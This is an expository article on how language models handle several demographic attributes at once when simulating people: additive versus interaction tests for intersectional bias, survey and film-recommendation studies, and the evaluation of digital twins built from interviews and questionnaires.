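Kelley's formula doesn't specify which group's average to use for someone who belongs to several groups. The simplest solution is to add up the effects of all the groups. A tester can check whether a model does this, uses only some of the attributes, or responds to the combination in a way that the separate groups don't predict.

### Addition and interaction

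A group's shift is the difference between its average answer and the average of the whole population. For people who belong to both group A and group B, the additive prediction is:

*additive prediction = population average + shift of A + shift of B*

Two attributes interact when their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that rates personas on anxiety and depression, with a Hindu man as the reference. The model rates a Hindu woman 3 points higher on anxiety and a Muslim man 4 points higher on depression. If it adds the two shifts, a Muslim woman gets both increases, which puts her √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference on a graph with one axis for each rating.

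The same model could also treat the two attributes in other ways:

| Treatment of the Muslim woman | Anxiety | Depression | Distance from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | +3.0 | +4.0 | 5.0 |
| Addition plus a 1.5-point interaction in the same direction | +3.9 | +5.2 | 6.5 |
| Both shifts shrunk by 30% | +2.1 | +2.8 | 3.5 |
| "Woman" ignored | 0 | +4.0 | 4.0 |

A tester cannot tell from distance alone whether a model has shrunk both shifts or ignored one, since either gives a distance below 5. The tester can distinguish the two cases only if the ratings move in at least two directions.

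### A common test that mistakes addition for interaction

Many audits report an intersectional bias, meaning one specific to a combination of identities, when a model treats the combination worse than each identity alone. The Muslim woman meets this condition because the combined shift has length 5 and the separate shifts have lengths 3 and 4, even though the model has only added the two shifts together. When two shifts are equally long, their sum is longer than either one if the angle between them is below 120°, so most pairs of unrelated biases would meet the condition.

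The same test can miss real interactions. If "Muslim" lowered anxiety by 4 points instead, the two shifts would nearly cancel and leave the Muslim woman 1 point from the reference. An interaction of 1.5 points could then put her at most 2.5 points from the reference, which is still less than the 4 points for "Muslim" alone.

Auditors often check such results by shuffling the identity labels among the personas and testing whether the effect is larger with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. But shuffling removes every effect of identity, so this test can show that identity matters but not that two attributes interact. Rahul and colleagues instead fitted a regression in which each attribute has its own effect and combinations have none, then measured how far each subgroup's average was from the regression's prediction. To estimate how large these gaps could be by chance, they kept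 the fitted effects and randomly flipped the signs of the residuals.

On 150 synthetic datasets with 738 subgroups each and no interactions, the common test with shuffled labels falsely flagged an average of 66.1 subgroups per dataset, compared with 0.09 for the additive test. The researchers then planted interactions of known size and gave both tests the better estimate of chance. The additive test found 84% of the planted interactions, compared with 32% for the common test.

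They also had 13 open models rate 10,000 synthetic Indian personas on 82 questionnaire items. Each persona had a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, economic status, religion and caste. On average, the additive test flagged 3.0% of the 738 subgroups and the common test flagged 7.1%. Both tests flagged only about nine of the same subgroups per model.

Combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation produced the most prominent interactions in every model. For example, the models rated queer transgender personas as more extraverted and less anxious than the separate effects of the two labels would predict. The typical difference in anxiety was only 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 21, and it weakened or disappeared in most models when the researchers reworded the prompts.

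A subgroup that the additive test doesn't flag may still contain an interaction. The main dataset had too few personas of each caste and class to test those combinations well, so the researchers also changed pairs of labels in otherwise identical personas. Changing Brahmin to Dalit and rich to poor working class produced a clear interaction in 12 of the 13 models.

The answer scale can create interactions too. Suppose a model's underlying rating is 4.0 for the reference persona and each of two identities adds 0.3. If the model can answer only in whole numbers, it gives 4 for the reference and for each identity alone, but 5 for both together, because 4.6 rounds up. On synthetic answers rounded this way, the additive test flagged at least one interaction in 20% of datasets with no planted interaction.

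Whether two effects add also depends on the units. If each of two identities triples the odds of a "yes" from a starting probability of 50%, each alone raises the probability to 75% and both together raise it to 90%. The effects don't interact when measured in odds, but they appear to when measured in percentage points, because adding the two 25-point increases predicts 100%.

A perfectly additive result doesn't show that a model uses every attribute. Every persona in the Indian dataset has all six attributes, so a model that ignored caste would have a caste shift of zero, and its ratings would still fit the additive prediction. To detect an attribute whose effect disappears when others are present, a tester has to compare the answers for A and B combined to the answers for A alone and B alone.

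### Real groups add up, but simulated groups mostly don't

Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, made this comparison for public opinion. From 15 waves of the American Trends Panel, a large US survey by Pew, they calculated how subgroups such as Black Republicans answered each question. Eight models then simulated the same subgroups from personas consisting of one, two or three demographic attributes. For each question, each model distributed 1,000 hypothetical respondents among the answer options.

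For the real subgroups, the shifts were close to additive. When the researchers rebuilt each pair's shift as a weighted sum of its two single-attribute shifts, the median weights were both 0.95, where exact addition would give 1. Studies of social groups in other fields often find a similar pattern. *Socioeconomic differences in body mass index in Spain* attributes 86% of the variation between groups to the separate attributes and 14% to interactions. But *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* points out that averages like these can hide one strong interaction among hundreds of groups.

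Rennard and Xypolopoulos used a model's errors to infer which attributes it had used, since those errors differ from group to group. On a question about paying bills, for example, GPT-4o-mini shifted its answers for people earning over $100,000 in the right direction from the population average, but 2.5 times too far. If a model uses both attributes of a persona, its error for the pair should resemble the sum of its errors for each attribute alone, but if it uses only one, the error should resemble the error for that attribute. The error for a single attribute was the better match in 75% to 82% of cases, depending on the model.

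These percentages overstate the difference from addition, because the researchers pick the better of two single attributes after seeing the answer, which gives a single attribute an advantage whenever random variation makes the comparison close. They measured this advantage by constructing artificial errors from GPT-4o-mini's real ones, with the model's usual run-to-run variation. When the artificial errors were exactly additive, a single attribute still won 40.3% of comparisons. When they followed only one attribute, it won 84.3%. GPT-4o-mini's actual figure was 78.4%, so its position between the two extremes is:

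*index = (78.4 − 40.3) / (84.3 − 40.3) = 0.87*

An index of 0 means a model adds the two attributes together, and 1 means it keeps only one. With each model's own random variation, the eight models scored between 0.83 and 0.95. The newest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, scored 0.90 and 0.83 on two of the survey waves. A model can have a high index without completely ignoring one attribute, since giving the other far more weight produces nearly the same result.

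Errors are an indirect measure, and a model's errors about different groups have a large part in common because it also misjudges the population as a whole. Adding two errors counts that part twice. Correcting for this hardly changed the result, with indices from 0.80 to 0.95. The researchers also compared shifts directly, which avoids the problem:

| | Sum of both shifts matches best | Expected from perfect addition with the same noise |
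|---|---|---|
| Real subgroups | 44.4% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.3% | 29.7% |

The squared distance of real subgroups from the population's average answer is 2.5 times as large with three attributes as with one. In the simulations, the sum of all three errors was the best match in 8% to 10% of cases. The expected share is 67.2% for perfect addition and 6.6% for a model that keeps one attribute.

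The result does not depend much on the prompt. The single-attribute share stayed about the same when the models answered as one person at a time, or when the researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters directly. Telling GPT-4o-mini to use both identities, or to reason step by step, made no difference. With Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning step by step raised the share from 79.7% to 85.5%. The researchers tried these instructions only on those two smaller models, so a current model that reasons at length might do better.

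### The attributes that disappear

A model could reasonably ignore an attribute that has little to do with the question, but these models often ignored the more relevant one. When they kept only one of two attributes, they kept the one with the larger effect on real opinion in just 53% to 58% of cases, compared with 50% to 52% by chance.

The models dropped race and religion more often than the real data justified, although these had the largest effects on real opinion overall. They kept race 9.5 percentage points less often than they should have, religion 5.0 points less often and gender 12.5 points more often. Race was also underused in the survey wave about racial issues. GPT-4o-mini kept majority identities and dropped minority ones:

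| Identity in the persona | Kept more or less often than justified, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| White | +16.3 |
| Protestant | +6.4 |
| Catholic | +3.9 |
| Black | −19.0 |
| Asian | −19.0 |
| Atheist | −20.7 |
| Hispanic | −22.3 |
| Jewish | −23.0 |

In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, most of the problem comes from the original training on text rather than the later training that makes chatbots cautious about race and religion. Llama already kept race 10.8 points too rarely before that later training, and the figure was about the same afterward. Mistral showed a similar pattern.

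A tester who measures only accuracy would probably not notice if the model ignored an attribute. For personas with two attributes, an average of 23.8% of GPT-4o-mini's simulated respondents would have to change their answers to match the real subgroup. Estimating the subgroup's answers by adding the model's own single-attribute predictions gave a slightly worse error of 24.7%, while adding the true single-attribute answers gave 6.2%. The model's main problem is misjudging each single-attribute group, so using both attributes would not help until those predictions improve.

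Adding more attributes doesn't reliably improve predictions in other tasks either. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) had five open models predict how people with given demographics would rate texts. The predictions usually agreed best with the real ratings when the prompt included no more than three attributes, and never when it included all eight. For toxicity ratings, Mistral 7B's agreement rose from 0.276 with no demographics to 0.323 with LGBTQ status and political affiliation, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

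This comparison somewhat favors small sets, because the researchers report the best result for each number of attributes, and there are 28 ways to choose two attributes from eight but only one way to choose all eight. But selection alone would not explain the peak, because it would favor sets of four, which can be chosen in 70 ways, more than any other size.

### Two cues in one conversation

The survey experiments record only a model's answers, so they can't show whether the model encoded an attribute that its answer doesn't reflect. Yan and colleagues studied both activations and answers in their film-recommendation experiment. GPT-4o wrote the experiment's 50 sets of matched dialogues. Each user message contains one hint about a group, or none in the neutral version, and the user then asks for five films.

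The activation contrast is the difference between a model's activations in the two versions, measured at the last token before the reply in the layers that patching had identified. The researchers compared the size of this contrast with how much the plot summaries of the recommended films differed between versions, and with how many more of the films GPT-4o labeled as associated with the group. A human working from the same definitions agreed with 93% of the labels for race but only 63% for age.

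Larger contrasts generally went with larger changes in the recommendations. The correlation reached 0.87 for Asian cues in Llama 3 8B. For Black cues, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across the five models when measured on plot summaries. For White cues, which had no significant effect on any model, it never exceeded 0.34.

To study combinations, the researchers wrote dialogues with two cues for each of two attributes, such as race and gender. They also made versions that kept the cues for one attribute and replaced the others with neutral phrases. They then tried to rebuild the contrast for the full dialogue from those two versions:

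*contrast with both ≈ a × contrast with the first + b × contrast with the second*

For race and gender in Llama, the average weights were 0.84 and 0.80, close to the 1 that exact addition would give for each. Across all models and attribute pairs, the fit averaged 0.646 with both single-attribute contrasts and 0.443 with only the better one, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The size of this gain is better evidence than the fact that the fit improved in every dialogue, because adding a second term can never make this kind of fit worse. Between 30% and 42% of the combined contrast remained unexplained.

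Yan and colleagues conclude that the models integrate both identities internally instead of dropping one. The activations clearly carry information from both sets of cues, but another result casts doubt on whether that information is mainly about identity. When the researchers rebuilt a contrast using another dialogue with cues for the same groups, the fit fell to 0.095. It should have been much higher if the contrasts mostly encoded "Black" or "woman", so most of what the models combined was specific to the foods, hobbies and phrases in the original dialogue. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't separate a group from the topics associated with it.

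### How the recommendations combine the cues

When both sets of cues were present, the plot summaries changed by 28% to 38% less than the sum of the changes for each set alone. This could mean the recommendations reflect one attribute more than the other, or that they reflect both more weakly. A difference in plot summaries has no direction, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

Part of the shortfall may also come from the measure. Changing a few phrases can change the films for reasons unrelated to the user's group, and the sum counts such changes twice. If this wording effect is 0.10 and each attribute adds another 0.10, each single-attribute change is 0.20 and their sum is 0.40. A model that simply added the effects of the two attributes would show a combined change of 0.30, which is 25% less than the sum. A list of five films also has limited room for two themes.

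Counting the films associated with a group gives a different result. For the first attribute in each pair, the average difference between the combined effect and the sum of the separate effects was almost zero, although many of the cues had little effect on their own. So the evidence that the answers reflect less than the sum of the cues depends on the measure.

Only 12 of 405 comparisons showed a significant interaction between attributes, and those came from three of the models. In Llama, replacing White cues with Black ones raised the share of films associated with a race by 26 percentage points when the other cues suggested a woman, but by 10 when they suggested a man.

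### Removing one of two cues

Yan and colleagues also tried to remove one attribute's influence from the recommendations while leaving the other's intact. They averaged the contrasts for that attribute across dialogues, removed the part that overlapped with the other attribute, and scaled the result to a direction *u* of length 1. While the model wrote its reply, they replaced each activation vector *h* in the chosen layers with:

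*h − s(u · h)u*

With *s* = 1, this deletes the component along *u*. Larger values reverse it; for example, *s* = 5 multiplies it by −4.

Across three models, films associated with the targeted attribute became significantly less common in 7 of 18 settings. In three of those, all in Mistral or Llama, films associated with the other attribute were unaffected. In the clearest case, targeting gender in Mistral lowered the share of gender-associated films by 16.9 percentage points and changed the share of race-associated films by only 0.4 points. The two attributes were harder to separate in Qwen3-8B. Targeting race in dialogues with race and age cues lowered the share of race-associated films by 13.0 points and the share of age-associated films by 10.4 points.

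These results use whichever strength had the largest effect. In all three selective cases, that strength was above 1, and none of the reductions was significant when the researchers deleted the component exactly. The directions can influence one attribute without the other, but this doesn't show that the model's own signals for the two attributes are neatly separable.

Exact deletion gives better evidence for Qwen3-8B. Deleting the race direction lowered race-associated films by 5.9 points in dialogues with race and age cues, while a random change of the same size did not lower them. The edits did little damage to general ability, as scores on a standard knowledge test fell by at most 2.8 points even at the highest strength.

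### Why a model might encode both attributes and answer from one

The survey and film results are compatible if a model encodes both attributes but relies mostly on one when it answers. Information about a group can remain in the activations even when the answers don't differ, as Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found with mortgage decisions. But the two experiments differ in so many ways that one cannot simply explain the other:

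| | Survey simulation | Film recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Stated in the prompt | Hinted at over several messages |
| Person | Hypothetical survey respondents | The model's own user |
| Task | Predict a group's opinions | Suggest five films |
| Measurements | Answers only | Activations and answers |

Rennard and Xypolopoulos leave open whether the models never encode the missing attribute or encode it and give it little weight. Some evidence suggests that race in particular is poorly encoded. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found that Mistral 7B's internal representations of attribute pairs were weaker and changed more with the wording of the prompt when the pair included race. Its representations of pairs based on age and education were strong and stable.

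Longer descriptions may also make a model's representations of different personas more alike. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) started with personas defined by age and gender, then added details such as education and decision style. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance between personas fell from 14.38 to 5.90, although adding information about people would normally preserve or increase the differences between them. The researchers measured distance using final-layer activations, averaged while the model wrote its responses. These activations are close to the output, so the drop may reflect more similar responses even if earlier layers still encoded the details.

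Running the survey experiment on an open model and saving its activations would help settle the question. The tester would choose personas whose answers don't reflect race, then check whether the middle-layer activations contain the difference that race produces when it is the only attribute. If they do, the tester can amplify that difference and see whether the answers shift as they do when only race is given. If the answers shift that way, the model had encoded race but hardly used it.

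### From combined labels to an individual

Real groups' answers are nearly additive, so a model with accurate knowledge of each group should give roughly additive answers too. Additive answers are therefore not evidence of harmful stereotyping. The model may still stereotype in the shift it applies for each attribute, which can be wrong even if the model adds the shifts correctly.

An interaction isn't evidence that a model understands the person either. When people think about an unexpected combination, such as a Harvard-educated carpenter, they look for an explanation and mention traits they attribute to neither Harvard graduates nor carpenters. A language model's answers might depart from addition because it reasons in a similar way, or because it learned a stereotype about that particular combination from text.

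Discarding a stated attribute is stronger evidence against an individualized user model. A model does this if a user says she is Black and a Republican and it answers as though she had mentioned only her party. That is acceptable when race has no bearing on the question, but relevance had little effect on which attribute the survey models kept. This evidence comes from simulated respondents, so testers still need to check whether the same happens when a user mentions the two attributes in separate messages.

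Even a model that combined group labels perfectly would be far from knowing the individual. In the survey question about paying bills, 34% of the population worried a lot, 40% a little and 26% not at all, so always guessing "a little" would be right 40% of the time. Among people earning $100,000 or more, the most common answer was "not at all", at 45%, so the best guess for someone in that group would be right only 5 percentage points more often than the best guess for the whole population. More attributes might narrow the possibilities further, but two people with identical labels would still get identical predictions.

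A tester can keep the labels fixed and change the personal evidence, as in the factorial design. For example, two users could both be high-earning Black Republicans, but one mentions large medical debts and the other mentions a paid-off house. If the model predicts that both worry equally about bills, it is still relying on the labels, even if it combines them well.

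## Simulating a particular person from demographics, questionnaires or interviews

If a language model uses evidence about the individual, it should predict someone's answers better after reading an interview with them than after reading their demographics. If it relies only on group expectations, the interview should help only by revealing more groups the person belongs to.

Researchers test this with digital twins, which are language models given rich data about one real person and asked to answer new questions as that person. They usually compare a twin with a demographics-only persona, which describes the same person by group attributes alone. Two large projects have made this comparison and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

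### Interviews with 1,052 people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. Their paper, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, first circulated as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI voice interviewer asked scripted questions about each person's life story, family, health, money and politics, and added about 82 follow-up questions of its own. Participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances, filled in a personality questionnaire and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

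The repeat shows how consistent people are. On the 150 GSS questions used for scoring, participants gave the same answer both times in 79.5% of cases. Normalized accuracy takes this into account:

*normalized accuracy = share of answers predicted correctly / share of answers the person repeats two weeks later*

A value of 1 means that the simulation predicts a person's answers as well as their own answers from another day do. The value can exceed 1. For example, someone who has a 90% chance of answering "yes" on each occasion repeats their answer only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a simulation that always predicts "yes" is right 90% of the time.

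For each simulation, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 material about a person in the prompt, leaving out the answer it had to predict, and asked it to answer as that person. The last column below shows the share of the gap each simulation closed between 59.3%, the accuracy of predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone, and 79.5%, the participants' own consistency.

| Material in the prompt | Accuracy | Normalized accuracy | Distance covered |
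|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race, party and ideology | 60.4% | 0.77 | 5% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 0.76 | 2% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.88 | 49% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.88 | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |

Normalized accuracy makes weak simulations look good. Giving everyone the most common answer already scores about 0.75, so a score of 0.77 from demographics alone reflects almost no knowledge of the individual. Using the interview closes half of the remaining gap to a perfect score, which is a large improvement.

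Other papers quote different figures for this study. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) cites normalized accuracies of 0.83 for interviews, 0.86 for interviews with surveys and 0.74 for demographics. The current version of the study reports the same 0.83 and 0.86 for GPT-4o, the older model the team used at first, but 0.71 for demographics.

The 2024 preprint reported 0.85 for interviews. The team later removed 27 GSS questions that nearly duplicated an interview question, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay. With Opus 5.5, restoring them raises the interview simulation's accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, so their removal probably explains the drop from 0.85 to 0.83. The later rise to 0.88 came with the switch to Opus 5.5. That switch helped the demographics-only persona about as much, so the interview's advantage hardly changed, from 9.4 points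 with GPT-4o to 9.0 with Opus 5.5.

### What the interview adds

The advantage of interviews over demographics comes mainly from what people said rather than how they said it. When Park and colleagues replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. When they instead randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy was 67.1%, and about three quarters of the advantage remained.

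But some of those facts are just more group labels. The interview script includes questions about education, religion, marital status, income and military service, none of which are in the demographics-only persona. A simulation could therefore improve by applying more stereotypes. Some of its inferences are clearly about one person, such as inferring that a participant has no supervisor because they have been on disability for 17 years. Others are closer to stereotypes, such as predicting someone's view of the death penalty from their remark that they are very liberal. The published comparison does not separate these two kinds of inference.

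Training a model on other people's answers does not replace information about the person being simulated. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on some participants' answers and tested it on the rest. It scored 62.2% when given only demographics and 75.2% when given interviews and surveys.

A conventional statistical model that used survey answers and demographics reached 72.6%, almost the same as Opus 5.5 with interviews and surveys. It was trained on about 840 other participants' answers to each question. That level of accuracy therefore requires information about which answers tend to go together, which Opus 5.5 had learned without training on this sample, but not anything like a theory of the person's mind. The statistical model could not make use of the interviews, however. From a numerical summary of the transcripts, it reached only 61.6%, no better than from demographics.

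### The Columbia mega-study

Twin-2K-500 is a public dataset for building digital twins. It contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions, including 279 from personality tests and 85 that measure cognitive ability. Toubia and colleagues reported that twins built from the dataset were 72% accurate on questions not used to build them, a normalized accuracy of 0.88, but did not compare the twins with demographics-only personas.

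Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a team based mainly at Columbia University, made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, including willingness to share a news article, attitudes toward hiring algorithms and interest in particular jobs. 1,784 people took part, and their digital twins answered the same questions.

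The team measured accuracy by closeness, not by exact matches:

*accuracy = 1 − average distance between the twin's answer and the person's / range of the scale*

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. The team also calculated a correlation for each outcome, which measures whether the people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers. These are the averages with GPT-4.1:

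| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic attributes | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twins did not differ significantly in accuracy from the demographics-only personas, and were only slightly more accurate than a model given no information about the person. Their advantage in correlation was clearer but still small. The model given no information had a correlation of 0.080, demographics added 0.065, and the hundreds of other answers added another 0.052. The 0.080 is above zero because participants in some studies saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers varied with the version.

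### Why accuracy can stand still while correlation rises

The two measures respond to different kinds of error. Suppose four people with the same demographics rate how much control they have over their lives, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Person | Own answer | Demographics-only prediction | Full-data prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Carla | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Dev | 5 | 3 | 7 |
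| **Average error** | | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Accuracy** | | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **Correlation** | | 0 | 0.96 |

The demographics-only persona gives everyone the same middling answer, which is never far wrong but cannot tell these people apart. The full-data twins put all four in the right order, but their answers are 1.5 points too high on average. That shift cancels out the benefit of knowing who feels more in control. (A correlation with a constant is undefined, and Peng and colleagues count it as 0.)

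Subtracting 1.5 from every full-data prediction reduces the average error to 0.5 and raises the accuracy to 0.92, whereas no constant shift would bring the average error of the demographics-only predictions below 1.5. The full-data twins therefore contain information about individuals that the original accuracy score does not reflect.

One outcome in the mega-study comes close to this example. On a measure of how much people felt they lacked control, full data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

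Correlation across people is the better measure of whether a model uses individual evidence, because a model that gives everyone the same answer cannot do well on it. A model can still raise its correlation by applying stereotypes, since groups differ in their average answers. The relevant figure is therefore the improvement in correlation over a demographics-only persona.

### Correlations within a person and across people

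A study can also correlate each participant's answers to several questions with the predictions for those questions, then average the correlations over participants. Park and colleagues' main correlations are within-person correlations of this kind. With interviews, they report 0.83 for the Big Five personality traits, which isn't directly comparable to the mega-study's much lower 0.197 because the two numbers measure different things.

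Within-person correlations are usually higher because nearly everyone gives higher answers to some questions than to others. Suppose a model predicts that everyone will answer 7 to "I love my family", 4 to "I follow the news" and 2 to "I would enjoy skydiving". For someone who answers 6, 3 and 2, the correlation is 0.99. But because the predictions are the same for everyone, they don't show who would enjoy skydiving more than others.

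In Park and colleagues' economic games, the choice of correlation even reverses the ranking of the simulations. Participants decided, for example, how much of $5 to give a stranger or how much to pay into a shared pot.

| Material in the prompt | Within a person, across games | Across people, within a game |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Interview | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.45 | 0.11 |
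| Participants' own choices two weeks later | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The interview slightly improves predictions of how people differ from one another, though these remain poor, and worsens predictions of how one person's choices vary between games. The within-person figures mostly reflect knowing which games lead people to hand over more money.

The personality results show a similar but smaller gap between the measures. The interview simulation scored 0.83 within a person and 0.56 across people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found the same pattern with several newer models. On decision tasks from Twin-2K-500, within-person correlations were medium to large, while most correlations across people were below 0.30. On about half of the tasks, the correlations across people were no better than random answers would produce.

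### Why the two projects disagree

Different measures explain only part of the conflict. When Park and colleagues correlated answers across people on GSS questions with ordered answers, the interview simulation scored 0.57. Their method estimates the correlation between the opinions underlying the answer categories, which tends to give higher values than an ordinary correlation but is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.57 and 0.197.

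**Overlap between the interview and the test.** Even after the near-duplicate questions were removed, the interview transcripts contained or implied many of the answers. Opus 5.5 read 200 transcripts and judged that they contained the answer to 10.5% of a person's GSS questions, and either contained or implied it for 41.4%. Coverage was much higher for facts about someone's life (70%) than for political attitudes (26%). The survey simulation also had answers to related questions. For example, when it predicted a participant's view of premarital sex, its input included their view of sex between teenagers.

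Finding a fact in a transcript uses individual evidence, but it is closer to reading comprehension than to modeling the person. When the interview neither stated nor clearly implied the answer to a question, the interview simulation was still 5 points more accurate than the demographics-only persona, so overlap between the interviews and the questions explains only part of the advantage. Outsiders cannot check the judgments about which answers were stated or implied, because the team has not released the interviews.

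**Relevance of the evidence to the question.** The interviews cover many of the same subjects as the GSS, whereas the mega-study's questions were about situations far removed from participants' earlier answers. The economic games are a useful comparison because they involve the same people and transcripts as the successful GSS predictions. No transcript stated how the participant would play, and Opus 5.5 found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. The average error was 0.27 of the possible range with demographics, 0.29 with interviews and surveys, and 0.28 when predicting the sample average for everyone. When the personal evidence had little bearing on the question, Park and colleagues got much the same disappointing result as the mega-study.

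Zhang and Ma tested the effect of relevance directly by varying the data given to the twins. The twins predicted answers to personality questions best with all the available data, but a subset relevant to personality worked nearly as well, and demographics alone did worse. The mega-study's results also fit this explanation, since correlations were lower for political outcomes and Twin-2K-500 contains few political questions beyond party and ideology.

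Kinzinger and Hartmann's results support the same conclusion. They built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run for 41 years, and tested them on 183 withheld questions from the same panel. Their best twins reached 78.8% accuracy on the closeness measure and a correlation of 0.590 across people. This test is easier than predicting reactions to a new experiment, because a panel's questions about work, family and money are closely related.

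Some answers are hard to predict because people don't answer consistently. Participants' choices in the games correlated only 0.44 with the choices they made two weeks later. If many of the mega-study's outcomes were equally unstable, its correlation of 0.197 would be less bad than it looks.

Twins also fail on some questions because the model can answer them correctly and the person cannot. In a classic experiment, people see a high or low number before estimating how many African countries there are, and their estimates shift toward that number. Zhang and Ma found that Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct number, 54, in 99.95% of cases. A twin that answers from the model's own knowledge will miss a person's mistakes, however much information it has about that person.

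**Leakage from training data.** A model's training data may include descriptions of a well-known survey or experiment. Peng and colleagues found that their digital twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a famous version of the experiment but not in a new one. Such leakage cannot by itself explain the interview's advantage, since the same model answered the same questions with the demographics-only persona, and participants' own answers were not public.

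Decades of published GSS results may have helped indirectly by teaching models which opinions go together, so that one opinion from an interview supports a guess about another. Nobody has published such results for a new question. This difference would make personal evidence more useful on the GSS than in the mega-study, even if no answers had leaked.

The choice of model and prompt affects how well a simulation works, but none of the variations in Peng and colleagues' mega-study came close to matching people's real answers. They also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, a fine-tuned model and different settings, and the best correlation they obtained was 0.232. A summary about a tenth as long as the full record worked about as well. Kinzinger and Hartmann found that accuracy was higher when the prompt listed a person's past questions and answers as a dialogue than when it turned them into a narrative.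 Letting the models reason first raised the correlation but not the accuracy.

Park and colleagues' demographic persona had five attributes, while the mega-study's had 14, including education, income, religion and religious attendance. A fuller demographic baseline leaves less for the other data to add. Nobody has tested the 14-attribute persona on the GSS participants, so the size of this effect is unknown.

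The relevance of the evidence to the question probably explains more of the conflict than anything else, because results for the GSS and the games differed within a single study that used the same people, model and transcripts. Current models can use evidence about an individual when it bears on the question. They are much worse at applying evidence about someone to an unfamiliar situation, as a general model of the person would let them do.

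### Similar answers with a different structure

Even an accurate twin's answers may not relate to one another as a person's do. Personality tests assume that each item reflects an underlying trait to some degree, called its loading. "I am talkative" might reflect extraversion strongly, and "I have an assertive personality" more weakly. Zhang and Ma compared these loadings between people and their twins. The twins usually reproduced most of the grouping of items into five traits, but more than half of the items had significantly different loadings, which were often stronger in the twins.

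A twin may therefore infer that someone is an extravert and answer every related question accordingly, even if the real person is talkative but hates being in charge. That would be stereotyping by personality type instead of demographic group. A tester can look for it by choosing people whose answers to related questions diverge and checking whether their twins' answers diverge in the same way.

### What a fair test needs

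The demographics-only persona should include every group label that appears in the interview or questionnaire it is compared with. If an interview mentions the participant's religion and education, the persona should include both. Otherwise, a gain from the extra labels will look like a gain from individual evidence. The tester should also report the accuracy of predicting the most common answer to each question for everyone, since that answer may already be right most of the time.

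A stricter control would give the twin an interview with another person with the same demographics. Both transcripts would then be equally long and detailed and suggest the same demographic groups. If the simulated person's own interview predicts their answers better than the other person's interview does, the model must be using something specific to them.

The questions should be written after the model's training data ends and without reference to the interview. A person or another model should sort them by whether the transcript contains the answer, implies it or offers only indirect clues. Reporting the results for each group separately would show how much of the model's accuracy comes from looking up facts and how much from inference. Participants should answer the questions again two weeks later, because a low score means little on a question that people themselves answer inconsistently.

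The main result should be the improvement in correlation across people, calculated separately for each question, with accuracy reported beside it. Measuring this improvement reliably takes many questions, because with 200 participants, chance alone typically moves the correlation on a single question by about 0.07, more than the 0.05 that full data added over demographics in the mega-study.

The tester should also vary the amount of relevant evidence the model receives. Kinzinger and Hartmann found that accuracy and correlation rose as the twins received more of a person's record, though the gains became smaller toward the end. If a model's predictions improve with relevant facts but not with an equal amount of irrelevant text, that is good evidence that the model is using the content of those facts.

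Finally, the tester should check whether the model can also make these predictions about its own user, by spreading the same facts across a participant's chat messages before asking for them. Judgments of people described in a prompt need the same check.

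## Separating a model's default, the group average and the individual

A model that answers a survey question as a particular person can get the answer right without using any evidence about that person. To find out where its answer comes from, a tester can ask the question three times: with no information about the person, with a demographic profile, and with the profile plus evidence about the individual. The final answer then splits into three parts:

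*answer = model default + shift for the group + remainder for the person*

The default is the answer the model gives with no information about the user. The group shift is how far the profile moves that answer, and the remainder is how far the individual evidence then moves it. The parts add up to the final answer by definition, so the equation doesn't show how the model computes that answer.

### One survey answer in three parts

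The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about their beliefs. One question asks for a view of competition on a scale from 1 (good) to 10 (harmful). Suppose Vesna, a 58-year-old bookkeeper, answers 8. Her own answer can be split in the same way, starting from the average of all respondents, and two models simulate her with these invented results:

| | Starting point | Group shift | Remainder | Answer |
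|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vesna | 4.5 | +1 | +2.5 | 8 |
| Model A | 4 | +1 | +2 | 7 |
| Model B | 6 | +1 | 0 | 7 |

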